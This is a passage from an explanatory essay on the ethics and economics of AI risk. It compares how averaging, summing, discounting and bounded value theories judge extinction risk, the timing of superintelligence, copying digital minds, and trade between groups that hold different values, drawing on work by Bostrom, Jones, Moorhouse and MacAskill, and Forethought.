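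Averaging gives an answer between these two. Suppose 100 billion people have lived with an average welfare of 5, and ten trillion future people would have a welfare of 10 if humanity survives. If a year's delay adds 130 million people at 5, it lowers the final average by about 0.00006, while extinction would lower it by about 5. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 78,000. If value instead has a ceiling that a single galaxy could nearly reach, losing three distant galaxies removes almost no value, and an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

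These figures leave out other dangers during the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a model by Binder that includes them. In this model, the best time to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the annual background risk. Pure discounting has the same effect as extra background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, then to justify waiting, each year of delay has to raise the chance of a safe launch by 0.1% without discounting, or by 1.1% at a discount rate of 1%.

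### Growth and the risk of extinction

Discounting can justify developing AI that is certain to kill everyone eventually. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that with a positive discount rate, the early gains from faster growth may outweigh the later loss. Suppose people would enjoy one unit of welfare a year forever without AI, but three units a year with AI until it causes their extinction. At a discount rate of 3%, developing AI is better if extinction is more than 13.5 years away. At 1%, extinction has to be more than 40.5 years away, and without discounting, developing AI is worse however late extinction comes. Besides a preference for earlier welfare, the paper's discount rate may also reflect short-sightedness and fear of extinction.

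Diminishing returns to consumption are different from discounting, and they can make a planner much more cautious. The economist Charles Jones studies them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, that the annual risk is 1%, and that the planner weighs only the final standard of living and the chance of surviving to enjoy it. Let c be consumption relative to today, and suppose today's welfare is 6.

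| Welfare at consumption c | Ceiling | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | None | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c | 7 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

Neither row uses time discounting. The planner stops earlier in the second row because today's welfare is already 86% of the maximum, so even infinite consumption would not justify a risk of extinction above 1 in 7.

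This ceiling also weakens the case for AI that eventually kills everyone. If unlimited consumption can raise annual welfare only from 6 to 7, the gain is worthwhile at a 3% discount rate only if extinction is at least 65 years away. But Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life can be very valuable even when extra consumption within each year adds little.

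The case for spending on AI safety does not depend on the far future. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates in a March 2025 draft that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

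### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom also counts only people alive now, but focuses on how long they could live. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence is safe, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it now would increase their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

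With a pure discount rate of 3%, the 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 are worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting favours caution here because the people at risk would lose years that come soon, while most of the years they could gain are centuries away.

The best launch date also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. This table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an initial risk of 50%. The last two columns keep the 3% discount rate but assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

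| Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Life twice as good, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29 years | Launch now | Wait 4.4 years |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 8.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years | Wait 3.6 years |

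Discounting can also shorten the wait before launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If the risk falls by 10% a year and life is twice as good after the launch, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

The diminishing returns in the last column apply to quality-adjusted years of life, not consumption. On the curve Bostrom uses, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, but the value of a life still has no maximum. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which years after about 70 add little value, and finds that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects this view because he thinks long lives seem unappealing mainly when people imagine the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might prevent.

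Under the model, a 96% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 96% of people, and either is acceptable if the survivors can expect 1,400 more years. Many people who might accept the first for themselves would never agree to the second. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, criticises the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom explicitly sets aside future generations and says the models do not imply any particular policy. He suggests developing advanced AI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

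### Copying digital minds

If minds can run as software, a civilisation can copy them using few resources. Suppose a computer can run either a million minds at welfare 10 or 100 million simpler minds at welfare 1. Summing favours the simpler minds, because their total welfare is ten times as high. Averaging favours the million minds if nobody else exists. If there is also a very large background population, averaging favours the simpler minds when that population's average welfare is 0, but the million minds when it is 2.

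Averaging can favour copying digital minds. If ten billion humans have a welfare of 5 and a digital mind has a welfare of 8, each copy of that mind raises the average. Ninety billion copies would raise it to 7.7, achieving 90% of the possible gain. Further copies would add little, and each new human at 5 would lower the average. Summing would count every new human and every new copy as an improvement. Both methods count identical minds in full, which the Saturation View rejects.

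Some digital lives might be extremely short. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine beings that run for a single task and then shut down. One mind that enjoys 10 units of welfare a year for a century has the same total welfare, 1,000 units, as 876,600 minds that each enjoy welfare at that rate for an hour. But average welfare per life is 1,000 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. A critical-level theory that subtracts one unit for each life gives the single mind a value of 999 and the short-lived minds a combined value of about −876,000. If restarting a program creates a new person, averaging and critical-level theories could make the number of restarts matter more than how good the minds' experiences are.

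Discounting by calendar time raises a different problem, because it favours minds that run quickly. A mind running at a thousand times human speed could live through a century in about 37 days. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that century would keep almost all its value, while a century at human speed would keep only 63%.

How digital minds are treated could matter enormously, whether we sum welfare or average it. Suppose ten trillion digital minds each have a welfare of 1 but could have had 5, while ten billion humans each have 8. Raising the digital minds to 5 would increase both total and average welfare roughly fivefold. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people will own such minds and treat them like any other software. They also worry that if digital minds have full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote humans, which would be a great loss if there is something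 distinctively important about human values.

### Whether a bound makes a great future easy to reach

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if value has a low ceiling, it is often not easy to achieve a mostly great future, one worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. A value function that caps the value of the whole universe may be almost linear in practice, so they look at caps on the difference humanity makes, even though these conflict with stochastic dominance. Whether a mostly great future is easy to achieve then depends on how the theory combines good and bad.

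Let G and B be the amounts of good and bad in a future, measured in solar systems. With *separate* capping, the value is f(G) − f(B). With *joint* capping, it is f(G − B). If f(x) = x/(x + ¼) for positive amounts, one flourishing solar system is worth 0.8. A future with ten good systems and one bad one is worth about 0.18 with separate capping, far less than the 0.95 for five good systems alone. With joint capping, the mixed future is worth 0.97, so it is the better option.

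Suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for things as bad as the rest are good. If good and bad are capped separately, the good is worth almost 1, but the bad adds up to one solar system's worth and subtracts 0.8, so the future is worth only 0.2. To be mostly great, it could contain no more than a quarter of a solar system's worth of bad. The world's wealth today is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent. If suffering weighs more heavily than happiness, the limit is stricter still.

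A higher cap is more forgiving. If we replace ¼ with 10²⁰, a civilisation that uses 10% of the stars well and 0.1% badly still gets about 83% of the best achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that raising the cap makes the theory closer to linear and abandons the intuition that one happy solar system is nearly enough, since that system would be worth only about 10⁻²⁰. They are right about the intuition, but value in this example is still far from linear at the scale of the reachable universe. Bounded theories can therefore be fairly tolerant of both waste and suffering if their defenders give up the intuition about one solar system.

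Under joint capping, even with a low cap, a civilisation that uses 60% of the stars well and 40% badly would get almost all the achievable value. The main objection that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise is "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of suffering exactly balance an equal or larger number of flourishing galaxies, the future is no better than extinction, but adding one flourishing solar system would raise its value from 0 to 0.8. A defender can reply that the same solar system would make the same difference in an otherwise empty universe. But it is hard to believe that such a small addition could make a future with a million galaxies of suffering mostly great.

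Joint capping also has the same problem with very bad futures as other bounded theories. Without a floor on value, it may favour extinction. If there is a floor and the world is already close to it, the theory may favour a coin toss between adding vast suffering and adding enough happiness to cancel out the suffering that already exists.

### Trade between linear and bounded theories

People with different theories of value could still divide resources in a way that satisfies nearly everyone. Forethought imagines a majority that wants a common-sense utopia and a minority that accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. The total utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority would have far more than the one solar system they need. Similarly, a minority that cared about digital minds could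 pay others to treat those minds well, if good treatment were cheap.

Two groups with linear theories have less to gain from trade. If each wants to use every galaxy for its own purpose, one group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. Both could still benefit from a use that each considers more than half as good as its favourite. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create minds with both. But Forethought thinks such compromises are unlikely to achieve much when the best use of resources is very specific on each theory.

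Threats could undo these gains. One group might threaten to create something another group finds terrible unless it gets more resources. Forethought considers how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future with and without such threats:

| Correct theory, if bad things do not weigh much more heavily than good ones | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uncertain, and unlikely if other theories want very different uses of resources | Unlikely |
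| Bounded, with joint capping | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with separate capping | Unlikely | Likely |

The last entry looks too optimistic. With separate capping and a low ceiling, one solar system's worth of suffering is too much, whether it comes from a threat, an accident or neglect. Under the agreement about the Milky Way, the majority would therefore have to make sure that the total utilitarians caused almost no suffering in 20 billion other galaxies. A group that sums welfare might accept some suffering in exchange for faster growth, and preventing it everywhere could require a far greater sacrifice than giving up one galaxy.

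The timing of an agreement also matters. Forethought notes that people who are not yet rich may care most about goods they can soon have enough of, so a bargain made now could satisfy them with few resources. Once AI has made them enormously wealthy, their remaining preferences may be linear in resources, such as wanting to own more galaxies or have more copies of themselves.
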